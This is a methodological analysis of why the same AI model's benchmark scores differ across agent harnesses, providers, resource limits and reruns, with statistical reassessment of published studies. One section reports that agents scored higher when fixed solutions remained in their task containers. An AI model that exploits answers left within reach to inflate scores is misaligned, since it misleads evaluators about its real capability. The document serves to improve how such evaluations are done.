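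The largest reported effect comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in this harness. In the game records, it thought for a long time before each move and made little progress. In a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

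Whether the official harness was faulty depends on what the score is for. Its designers kept it simple to expose models' weaknesses and make comparisons fairer. OpenAI objects that its models are trained and deployed to use their earlier reasoning. The 13.3% score is misleading for someone who wants to know what GPT-5.6 Sol can do in a product. It still correctly measures the model in the common harness, but that harness puts models trained to rely on earlier reasoning at a disadvantage.

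The provider serving a model can lower its score even when the harness uses the right API. Epoch AI tested five open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and averaged the scores over four runs. Every model's score varied by provider, and providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. The questions need no tools, so an agent's harness could not have caused these differences.

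When Epoch AI compared providers, some refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch AI retried each refused question up to three times and counted it as wrong if the retries failed, which lowered those providers' scores substantially. It used this rule only for the comparison, but normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the scores it publishes. A tester who skips that step will publish a lower score for the same model.

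Other replies exceeded a ten-minute limit or repeated the same passage until they reached the maximum length. In an agent, a reply that breaks off early can do more damage than a single wrong answer, because it may end the trial. This can happen when the reply breaks off before the tool call and the harness treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the job.

A provider can also ignore a setting without reporting an error. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120B on Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter, the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels because the setting never arrived correctly. A tester who ran only the highest level would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

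### Computing resources

Anthropic found a fault in its own setup after noticing that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing with container errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount of each resource it guarantees and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief rise in memory use could end a trial. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

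Anthropic's experiment, published in February 2026, varied only these resources, in six settings from strict enforcement to no limit.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to three times the recommendation removed almost two-thirds of the errors but did not clearly raise the pass rate, because most of the crashed trials were not on the way to a correct solution. The number of infrastructure errors is therefore only an upper bound on the number of tasks that failed only because of them.

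With no memory limit, the pass rate rose by almost 4 more points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided error had become a solved task, more than half of that gain would have come from trials that had not been crashing. The extra memory let the agent use methods that would otherwise have failed. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. Extra memory therefore corrects a fault in the setup up to a point, after which it makes the test easier.

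The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed amount and the limit separately, and being skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the setups are known to match. Anthropic did not test whether some harnesses need more memory than others. A harness that runs inside the container shares the task's memory, so a strict limit could hurt a large harness more than a small one.

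Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores, including an eight-hour limit for every task. Frontier models now rarely run out of time. One remaining problem also involves a setting. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its maximum output length, and the maintainers had not turned on the option that allows longer output.

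### Answers within the agent's reach

A low score can also be correct when the higher score it is compared with is inflated. An agent that can find the answers in its environment may score higher without being more capable. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their task containers still held code from after the fix. They removed it and retested nine models in OpenClaw on the 300 affected tasks. No score rose, and the drops ranged from 0.6 to 8.0 points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 84.7% to 76.7%, while GPT-5.5 changed by about a point or less.

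Unequal drops like these can reverse a ranking. On the full benchmark after the cleanup, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.0% to 77.1%. If the solutions Claude lost in the cleanup still counted, Claude would lead by about 6 points.

Harnesses come with different tools, so some give an agent more ways to find the answers than others. Zheng and colleagues could switch off OpenClaw's web and memory tools in its settings. GenericAgent has no such switch, so they told it in the prompt not to use the web tools, which is weaker protection than removing them. A fair comparison has to block access to the answers in the environment itself, as Liu and Han did when they cut off web access for every harness.

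### Telling a fault from a harness effect

In repair benchmarks, the quickest way to check for a setup fault is to measure the share of patches that the runner could not apply. *Claw-SWE-Bench* shows that a working adapter can keep this share below 1.5%. If one harness has a much higher share than another, the tester should fix that harness's adapter before comparing scores.

Trials with no steps, no tool calls or no submitted answer are harder to interpret. In the *Mingbird* tests, OpenCode made no tool calls on 21 of 72 combinations of model and task. That could be a setup fault, but small models sometimes stop early even when the setup works, as the 30B Nemotron did when it had no plan. The model's raw reply usually shows which explanation is right. If the reply is empty, or contains a tool call that the harness failed to recognize, the connection between the model and the harness is at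 fault. If the model wrote a complete answer in prose and stopped, the harness did not get it to act, and the low score is a real effect of the harness.

The best way to check whether timeouts caused a low score is to run the same configuration again with more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses ran different models. With the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2. With up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

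Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the gap mostly reflected speed rather than what the agent could solve. The original gap was not simply an error, because a slow harness is a disadvantage for a user in a hurry. A slow API can also cause timeouts, and Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect. Logging time spent waiting for the model separately from time spent running commands helps distinguish a slow server from a harness that takes too many steps.

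Agents fail some tasks in every harness because the tasks are broken. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 12 of those had broken after release, for instance because a software package had changed. Running the benchmark's own reference solution catches tasks that break this way, but it misses graders that accept the reference solution and reject other valid ones. After repairs, mostly to the grading, the pass rate on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%.

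An adapter can also make a task impossible. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four tasks from GAIA2, the successor to GAIA, in which the grader waited for simulated events that the adapter never triggered, so every trial timed out whatever the agent did. When every model and harness scores zero on a task, that is a reason to inspect the task before calling it hard.

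The most general check is to reproduce a known score. Shi and colleagues test an adapter by running the same agent, model and settings several times on both the original benchmark and the adapted one, then comparing the average scores. Epoch AI checks outside providers similarly, by trying to match known scores. Missing the known score by a few points on a benchmark the size of GPQA-Diamond doesn't prove that anything is wrong. In Epoch AI's tests of gpt-oss on that benchmark, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and sampling settings, and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much.

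Reproducing a published score tests only the components used in that run. If a tester matches a published score for mini-SWE-agent, the model, provider and runner are probably working. The adapter for OpenCode could still be broken, so each harness in a comparison needs its own check.

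## How far apart are published scores for the same model?

Published scores for one model on one benchmark can differ by more than 30 points between harnesses. Most of these scores come from a single run. Few are published with session records, so readers usually can't check whether a low score is due to a setup fault. How much readers can learn about the harness from such a gap depends on who ran the agents and how they chose the harnesses.

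### The SWE-bench submissions

The largest collection of such scores is the SWE-bench leaderboard, where teams submit results from their own agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited the published results without running any models. The audit included 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. The weakest solved 2 of the 500 tasks and the strongest solved 396.

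The auditors had to work out which model and harness each submission used. Only 61 submissions had a single usable model tag, and the tags were inconsistent ("claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet" are the same model). They had to take the harness from the submission's name. The resulting grid of 34 harnesses and 30 models had only 55 of its 1,020 cells filled, so the average harness appeared with fewer than two models.

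Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between the highest and lowest score was 78 tasks, or 15.6 points. Three models had many harnesses:

| Model | Harnesses | Gap between highest and lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 149 tasks (29.8 points) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 99 tasks (19.8 points) |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 78 tasks (15.6 points) |

Changing the model within one harness produced a median gap of 12.0 points, slightly less than changing the harness.

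The harness gaps look enormous next to the 8.8 points that separate the top thirty leaderboard entries, partly because those entries were selected for their high scores. A better yardstick is how large a lead must be to be statistically significant. Neighboring entries in the top thirty typically differ by one task in total, but 61 tasks are solved by only one of the two. With that many disagreements, a lead would have to be about 16 tasks, or 3 points, to be significant by the usual test, and none of the 29 neighboring pairs passes. A gap of 78 tasks is far too large to be explained by which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

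The spread in scores could still come partly from things other than the harness. Five pairings of model and harness appear more than once on the leaderboard, and the gap between each pairing's best and worst submissions ranged from 13 to 116 tasks, with a median of 27 (5.4 points). Teams kept developing their harnesses between submissions, so these are not reruns of the same version. The widest gap, 23 points, was between versions of AI/Run, a harness from the software company EPAM, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

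Liu and colleagues point out that the median harness gap is 2.9 times the median gap between repeat submissions. This ratio overstates the difference, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of scores. If scores vary only by luck and follow a normal distribution, nine scores span 2.6 times as much as two, on average. If two submissions of one pairing typically differ by 5.4 points, nine would span about 14 points even if the harnesses differed no more than successive versions of one harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores span 29.8 points, about twice that.

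Part of the 29.8-point gap may also come from a difference between models. Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and only some of the leaderboard's tags include the date suffix that distinguishes them.

Harnesses also differ in how many attempts they make. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that some harnesses generate several solutions and choose one to submit, which raises the score and the cost. A harness that submits its only attempt would look worse in the audit even if its prompt and tools were just as good. The extra attempts are part of the harness, but a buyer could get much of the same benefit by running a simpler harness several times.

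Finally, each team chose its own model and harness and decided how much effort to spend on them. A high score might come from a good harness, months spent adjusting the harness to this benchmark, or a model that happened to suit it. The audit can't separate these causes, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does. It does show that a reader who knew only the model's name could easily have mispredicted a given agent's score by 15 points.

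### Does a harness add the same number of points to every model?

If switching harnesses changed every model's score by the same amount, readers could correct for it. For example, if one harness raised scores by 10 points compared with another, they could subtract 10 points and compare the models fairly.

Liu and colleagues tested whether one harness leads another by the same amount with every model. They compared the leads with two models at a time, using every set of two harnesses and two models for which all four scores existed. AI/Run led SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of 44 tasks, or 8.8 points.

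To test whether the difference of 44 could come from the choice of tasks, they drew 500 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. They did this 100,000 times for each of nine such comparisons. After a correction for running nine tests, six differences were statistically significant, including the difference of 44 (p = 0.0035).

The test treats each pairing's score as fixed, however, and AI/Run's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the average of those three very different submissions. The average is 263 tasks, which puts SWE-agent at 168. Using each submission separately gives a different answer every time:

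| AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tasks solved | Lead over SWE-agent | Lead minus the 51 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest submission | 198 | 30 | −21 |
| Middle submission | 277 | 109 | +58 |
| Highest submission | 314 | 146 | +95 |
| Average | 263 | 95 | +44 |

AI/Run helps the newer model more if its lowest-scoring submission is used, but the older model more if either of the other two is used. The 44-task difference therefore reflects AI/Run's development as much as how the two models respond to a harness. Liu and colleagues also repeated the tests with the best submission for each pairing, and five of the nine differences remained significant. That is reassuring about the overall pattern, but most pairings have only one submission, so the choice of submission can't make their results more reliable.

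In two of the comparisons, the better harness depended on the model. Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of stages, and AI/Run ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with a difference of 75.5 tasks. The order of AutoCodeRover and AI/Run also reversed, with a difference of 83 tasks. These differences are larger and harder to explain away, and they suggest that no fixed correction for the harness would work on this leaderboard.

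Another result in the audit seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts each score by adding a harness effect and a model effect to an overall average, with no interaction between the two. On the 20 pairings that shared enough harnesses and models to be compared, the formula had an R² of 0.989, meaning it explained 98.9% of the variation in the scores.

The close fit is weak evidence for the formula. The 20 pairings involve 10 harnesses and 7 models, so the formula has 16 adjustable numbers: the average, nine harness effects and six model effects (the tenth harness effect and the seventh model effect follow from the others). Fitting 16 numbers to 20 scores leaves only four degrees of freedom for detecting an interaction, and even random scores would give an R² of about 0.79 on average.

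The same formula gives a range of 37.6 points between the best and worst harness, and 47.9 points between the best and worst model. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the two ranges are similar in size. Even this conclusion depends on which harnesses and models were among the 20 pairings, since one very poor harness would widen the harness range.

### Comparisons by Epoch AI

Epoch AI runs models itself, so it can compare harnesses without relying on each team's submission. It reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. It says the harness affects overall performance more than any other choice in setting up such a benchmark.

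Epoch AI's figures of "up to" 11% and 15% are among the most quoted on the subject, but people often conclude more from them than they support. Each is the largest gap found for that model, and Epoch AI's article doesn't give the underlying scores or the number of runs. The percentages could also mean either percentage points or relative changes. Zhang and colleagues quote the larger figure as percentage points, which is the more natural reading.

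Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness can matter as much as the model. Along with the 15-point difference, they cite a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 when only the harness changed, and gaps of up to nearly 48 points on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A few large examples are enough to support their main demand, that anyone who publishes a score also disclose the harness. But these examples don't show how large the gap usually is, since each attracted attention because it was large.

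Earlier figures that Brand and Denain collected for Epoch AI show how much such examples can vary:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%, and 70.2% with a custom harness.
- GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless.
- DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% in Agentless.

The DeepSeek gap of almost 25 points is the least informative of the three. Two organizations ran the model in two setups, and Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch AI's harness at all, so they failed the task. They don't say how much this affected DeepSeek's model. If it was one of those models, much of the gap could come from failed tool calls that a small repair to the harness would have fixed.

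### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Luck is less of a problem on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Each submission needs five trials per task, and submitters may not change the time limits or computing resources. According to Guo and colleagues, the gaps between harnesses running the same model are much larger than the standard errors of most of those entries. The leaderboard's exact order is still unreliable. A LessWrong post, *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings: luck or skill*, found that 24 of 25 neighboring pairs of agents differed by no more than noise, with ranks 5 to 13 all between 62% and 67%.

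*How good is your harness?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimated statistically how much of the variation in these scores came from the model and how much from the harness. It found that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

If the benefit of a harness depends on the model, the gain from the best harness is an average over the models that were run in it, and a particular model may gain much more or nothing. The gain also depends on which harnesses the best one is compared with. A leaderboard that includes a few poor harnesses nobody would have chosen makes the choice of harness look more important.

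The time limit explains some of the variation too. The gap Buchanan and colleagues measured between Codex and Terminus-2 mostly closed when the agents had more time. The leaderboard doesn't allow extra time, so the differences between harnesses in its scores partly reflect speed.

Submitters to the leaderboard also choose and tune their own harnesses, and others can't always reproduce their scores. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes a method for finding better harnesses automatically, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% with ForgeCode on the leaderboard, 76.4% with the automatically found harness, and 74.7% with the hand-built Terminus-KIRA. The paper also reports a failed attempt to reproduce ForgeCode's score from the public code, and suggests that the submission may have used components outside it. Excluding ForgeCode reduces the gap between the highest and lowest scores from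 7.1 points to 1.7.

### Office and professional tasks

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-chosen harnesses by running every model in every harness themselves. Yao and colleagues did this in the first version of Harness-Bench, running eight models in six harnesses on 106 tasks, such as repairing a program or turning a spreadsheet and a policy document into a report. The NanoBot harness averaged 76.2 out of 100 and OpenClaw averaged 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points.

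Luck can't explain this gap, because each harness's average covers 848 trials, even though each combination ran only once per task. The gap was still 21.6 points on task completion alone, so it doesn't come mainly from having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade how well the agent had worked.

But the order is reversed in the current version of Harness-Bench, which covers ten models and seven harnesses. NanoBot comes last with 59.7 and OpenClaw is near the top with 65.5. OpenClaw also came first and nanobot last of the five harnesses tested on Zheng and colleagues' repair tasks. The models, tasks and harness versions all changed between the two versions of the benchmark, so it is unclear what reversed the order. OpenClaw's defaults may have been a poor fit for the first set of tasks, or the first setup may have had a fault. Either way, the 23.8 points shouldn't be quoted as the size of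 the harness effect.

In the current version, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the ten models. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, had a gap of 39.2 points between OpenCode and Goose. That is more than four times the gap for any other model, so reporting only the largest gap would overstate the typical difference.

Summaries of a study can also cite only its largest harness gap. *Doc2Harness* (2026) describes Claw-SWE-Bench as finding a 27.4-point effect for the harness and a 29.4-point effect for the model, but Claw-SWE-Bench found two harness gaps, and the other was 12.5 points.

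The strongest evidence that the harness matters less than the model comes from *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work such as preparing machining instructions or judging chest X-rays. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) gave every harness the same 14 tools for controlling a desktop, which removed one large difference between them. GPT-5.5's scores then ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses, a spread of 4.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's scores had a spread of 7.2 points across three. Across twelve models running in OpenClaw, the spread was 16.8 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that scores vary roughly three times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of harness.

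That ratio depends heavily on what they compared. Their main results, which differ slightly from the figures in this analysis, include harnesses and models that the analysis leaves out:

| Model | Pass rate in each harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex 26.2%, ALE-Claw 24.2%, OpenClaw 22.8%, Cursor 22.5%, Droid 20.1% | 6.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cursor 21.5%, ALE-Claw 19.5%, OpenClaw 16.1%, Claude Code 14.1%, Droid 13.8% | 7.7 points |
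| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code 17.1%, OpenClaw 10.1% | 7.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw 22.3%, ALE-Claw 12.8%, Codex 7.4% | 14.9 points |

The gap for GPT-5.4 is almost as wide as the gap between the twelve models, but it may not be a true harness effect. Codex is OpenAI's own harness and gave GPT-5.5 its best score, so 7.4% for the previous model looks suspicious. Only the session records could show whether something in the setup went wrong. ALE-Claw is also a simplified version of OpenClaw, written by Sun and colleagues. Their scores are within 1.4 points of each other with GPT-5.5 but 9.5 points apart with GPT-5.4.

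The twelve models range from the best available at the time to much weaker ones. In OpenClaw, the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 22.8%, 16.1% and 15.8%, a gap of 7.0 points between the highest and lowest. For someone choosing among those three, the choice of harness affected the score about as much as the choice of model.

The range of a set of scores also tends to grow with the number of scores. If models and harnesses varied equally, the range across twelve models would still be about 1.4 times the range across five harnesses and 1.9 times the range across three. After correcting for this, scores varied about 2.4 times as much across models as across harnesses running GPT-5.5, but only 1.2 times as much as across harnesses running Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are rough because only some configurations ran more than once, and the 6.1-point gap for GPT-5.5 is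 a difference of only nine tasks out of about 150.

### Older and weaker models

Nearly all the largest gaps are for models that newer ones have surpassed, and several findings suggest that stronger models depend less on the harness. Epoch AI states this directly. In the first version of Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. In the SWE-bench audit, the gap was 29.8 points across nine harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.8 points across eight for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. The scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, were within 0.2 points of each other in Liu and Han's three harnesses.

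One explanation is that stronger models can work around a poor tool or an unhelpful prompt. Another is that SWE-bench Verified has become too easy to show the difference. The ten best submissions all solve 285 of its tasks and all fail 51, so their scores can differ only on the other 164. On *Agents' Last Exam*, where no agent in the study passed much more than a quarter of the tasks, changing the harness still moved the scores of some of the strongest models of early 2026 by 6 to 8 points.

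Newer scores on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra second with 34.2%. Each model ran in its native harness, Claude Code for Opus and Codex for Astra, so the 4-point lead could come from either the model or the harness. Liu and colleagues argue that the decisive test would run the same harnesses with the same models under one evaluation runner. *When Agents Fail* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, pairing harnesses with multiple models on six benchmarks.

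## Does changing the harness move a score more than rerunning it?

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice usually gets two different scores. If it scores 3 points higher with one harness than with another, the gap could come from the harness or from luck. Rerunning each configuration helps distinguish the two by showing how much the score varies when the harness stays the same. Most published comparisons skip this step because it at least doubles the cost.

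### How far reruns spread

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times. Within each configuration, the highest and lowest pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

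Scores varied just as much at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token, because the servers' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. Two temperature-zero runs of one Django task were identical for 93 tokens, until the model wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one and "check" the source in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

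The 6-point figure is the range of ten runs. Most comparisons involve only two, so it overstates how much their scores differ by chance. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Two runs with that standard deviation differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than about 4 points one time in twenty.

The number of runs needed per harness also depends on σ, the standard deviation between runs. To detect a true difference of Δ points 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)² runs of each harness. If σ is 1.5 points, that means 2 runs of each to detect a 5-point difference, 9 for a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference.

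### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han used reruns as a control in a harness comparison. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one of the three. All trials used the same evaluation runner and had no web access. They aligned the step limit across harnesses and, for some models, the compaction point, but left most other settings at the developers' defaults.

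The table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks each run solved. The other 447 tasks were kept separate, and eight that need a web service for grading were excluded.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
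| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

A gap between harnesses can disappear on a rerun. HY4-Preview solved five more tasks with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode in the first run, a lead of 11 points. In the second run, it solved 24 tasks with each of the three harnesses.

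Each harness scored higher than the others on two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When scores were averaged over the seven models, the largest gap between any two harnesses was 1.5 points, which chance alone could easily produce.

Four of the models also ran on the larger set, where 445 tasks could be graded. The table gives pass rates:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
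|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points above mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code has the most fixed text per call of the harnesses and mini-SWE-agent has the least, so the extra text made almost no difference on average.

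But the average may hide small effects in opposite directions. Claude Code was 1.8 and 1.4 points behind with the two Qwen models, and 1.6 and 2.0 points ahead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. A test of whether the gap is the same for all four models gave p = 0.06, close to significant. For any one of these models, the data rule out a gap of more than 5 points between the two harnesses, but a gap of 2 points is still possible.

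DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant. A team that made only one run could have reported either a harness effect or no difference, depending on which run it made.

Liu and Han also tested other kinds of work, mostly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, both runs in every harness scored between 87.0% and 88.8%, which rules out a gap of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code scored highest in the first run and lowest in the second. On 50 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the three harnesses solved 20, 19 and 20.

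### How many tasks change outcome

Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning did. On the hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% between reruns, 13% between two harnesses with the same model, and 26% between two models in the same harness. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, 6 to 8% of outcomes changed between reruns and 7 to 8% between harnesses.

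Equal flip rates don't prove that the harness has no effect. Suppose reruns flip 6 of 45 tasks, and a better harness reliably solves one more task. The flip rate and the pass rate would both rise by about 2 points, but the rise in the flip rate would be too small to see in medians like these.

If a harness were better at certain tasks, it should do better on the same ones in a second run. With the two Qwen models on the hard tasks, there were 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved the task in each run. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in the other 7, as expected from chance. When Liu and Han compared the two models in this way, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 cases. With so few cases, even the 10 of 15 could be luck.

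The other check compared which source files the agent had edited by the end of each trial, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of files. The overlap was 0.80 between reruns, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed. Most of these repairs involve a single file that almost every trial finds, so the overlap is high even between different models. Changing the model still affected which files the agent edited, but changing the harness had no detectable effect.

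### What 45 tasks can detect

Two runs on the hard tasks typically disagree on 6 of the 45. The other 39 tasks provide no evidence about which harness is better, because both runs solved them or both failed. If the harnesses are equally good, each of the 6 disagreements is like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

| Split of the 6 disagreements | Gap in pass rate | p-value |
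|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 13.3 points | 2 × 1/64 = 0.03 |
| 5 to 1 | 8.9 points | 2 × (1 + 6)/64 = 0.22 |
| 4 to 2 | 4.4 points | 2 × (1 + 6 + 15)/64 = 0.69 |

The p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if one harness wins every comparison. A harness could solve 9% more of the tasks than its rival, and the difference would still not be statistically significant. Liu and Han calculate that a study of 45 tasks would detect a true gap of 13 percentage points only about half the time.

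Much smaller gaps are detectable with the larger set of 447 tasks. If two runs disagree on 14% of the tasks, or about 63, the difference is significant when one run solves 40 of them and the other solves 23. That is a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.8 points. Chance can shrink a real lead as well as inflate it, so the true gap has to be about 5.2 points for the test to detect it four times in five.

### OpenCode's losses and gains

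Liu and Han found gaps between harnesses larger than reruns would explain. In the clearest case, which used Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 7.9 points below Claude Code and 9.2 below mini-SWE-agent on the larger set.

The likely cause is the 32,000-token limit on a single reply. In 34 trials, OpenCode ended the session when a reply hit this limit, and 33 of those trials failed, nearly all with no changes to the code. Replies in Claude Code hit a limit in 52 trials, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended at a limit.

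This explanation probably covers only part of the gap. Leaving out the tasks on which either harness hit a limit reduces OpenCode's deficit to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han also raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks and ran each task twice at each limit. OpenCode solved 99 of 146 trials at the higher limit and 86 at the lower one, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). That gain would add about 1.5 points to OpenCode's score on the full set, or somewhat more if it sometimes hits the limit on other tasks too.

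Adding Claude Code's instruction to continue made little difference. Liu and Han reran 41 tasks that had failed because of the limit. This time, OpenCode solved 58.5% of the trials unmodified and 63.4% with the instruction. Most replies weren't cut off in the rerun, so the instruction rarely applied. The model could solve many of these tasks, and whether it hit the limit was partly luck.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the best harness on the 45 hard tasks. It solved 27 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average lead of 14 points. This lead is weaker evidence of a harness effect than the deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. It held up in a rerun, but it was the largest of 21 gaps on the hard tasks and shrank to under 2 points on the larger set.

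### Other controlled comparisons

Other studies have also run several models through the same set of harnesses, with similar results. None of them compares the score differences between harnesses with those between reruns the way Liu and Han do.

| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Runs of each configuration | Gap between best and worst harness, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 7 and 3 | 45 | 1 to 3 | 3.7 to 14.4 points |
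| Liu and Han, larger set | 4 and 3 | 445 | 1 or 2 | 1.8 to 9.2 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 and 3 | 50 | 1 | 2 and 8 points |
| HarnessTax | 7 and 3 | 30 from each of two benchmarks | 3 | a few points |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 and 3 | 642 | 1 | 0.9 to 7.5 points |

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. That 8-point gap is four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points. Eight of Goose's trials with MiniMax ended at a 40-turn limit that OpenCode didn't have. OpenHands had the same limit and still reached 46%, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

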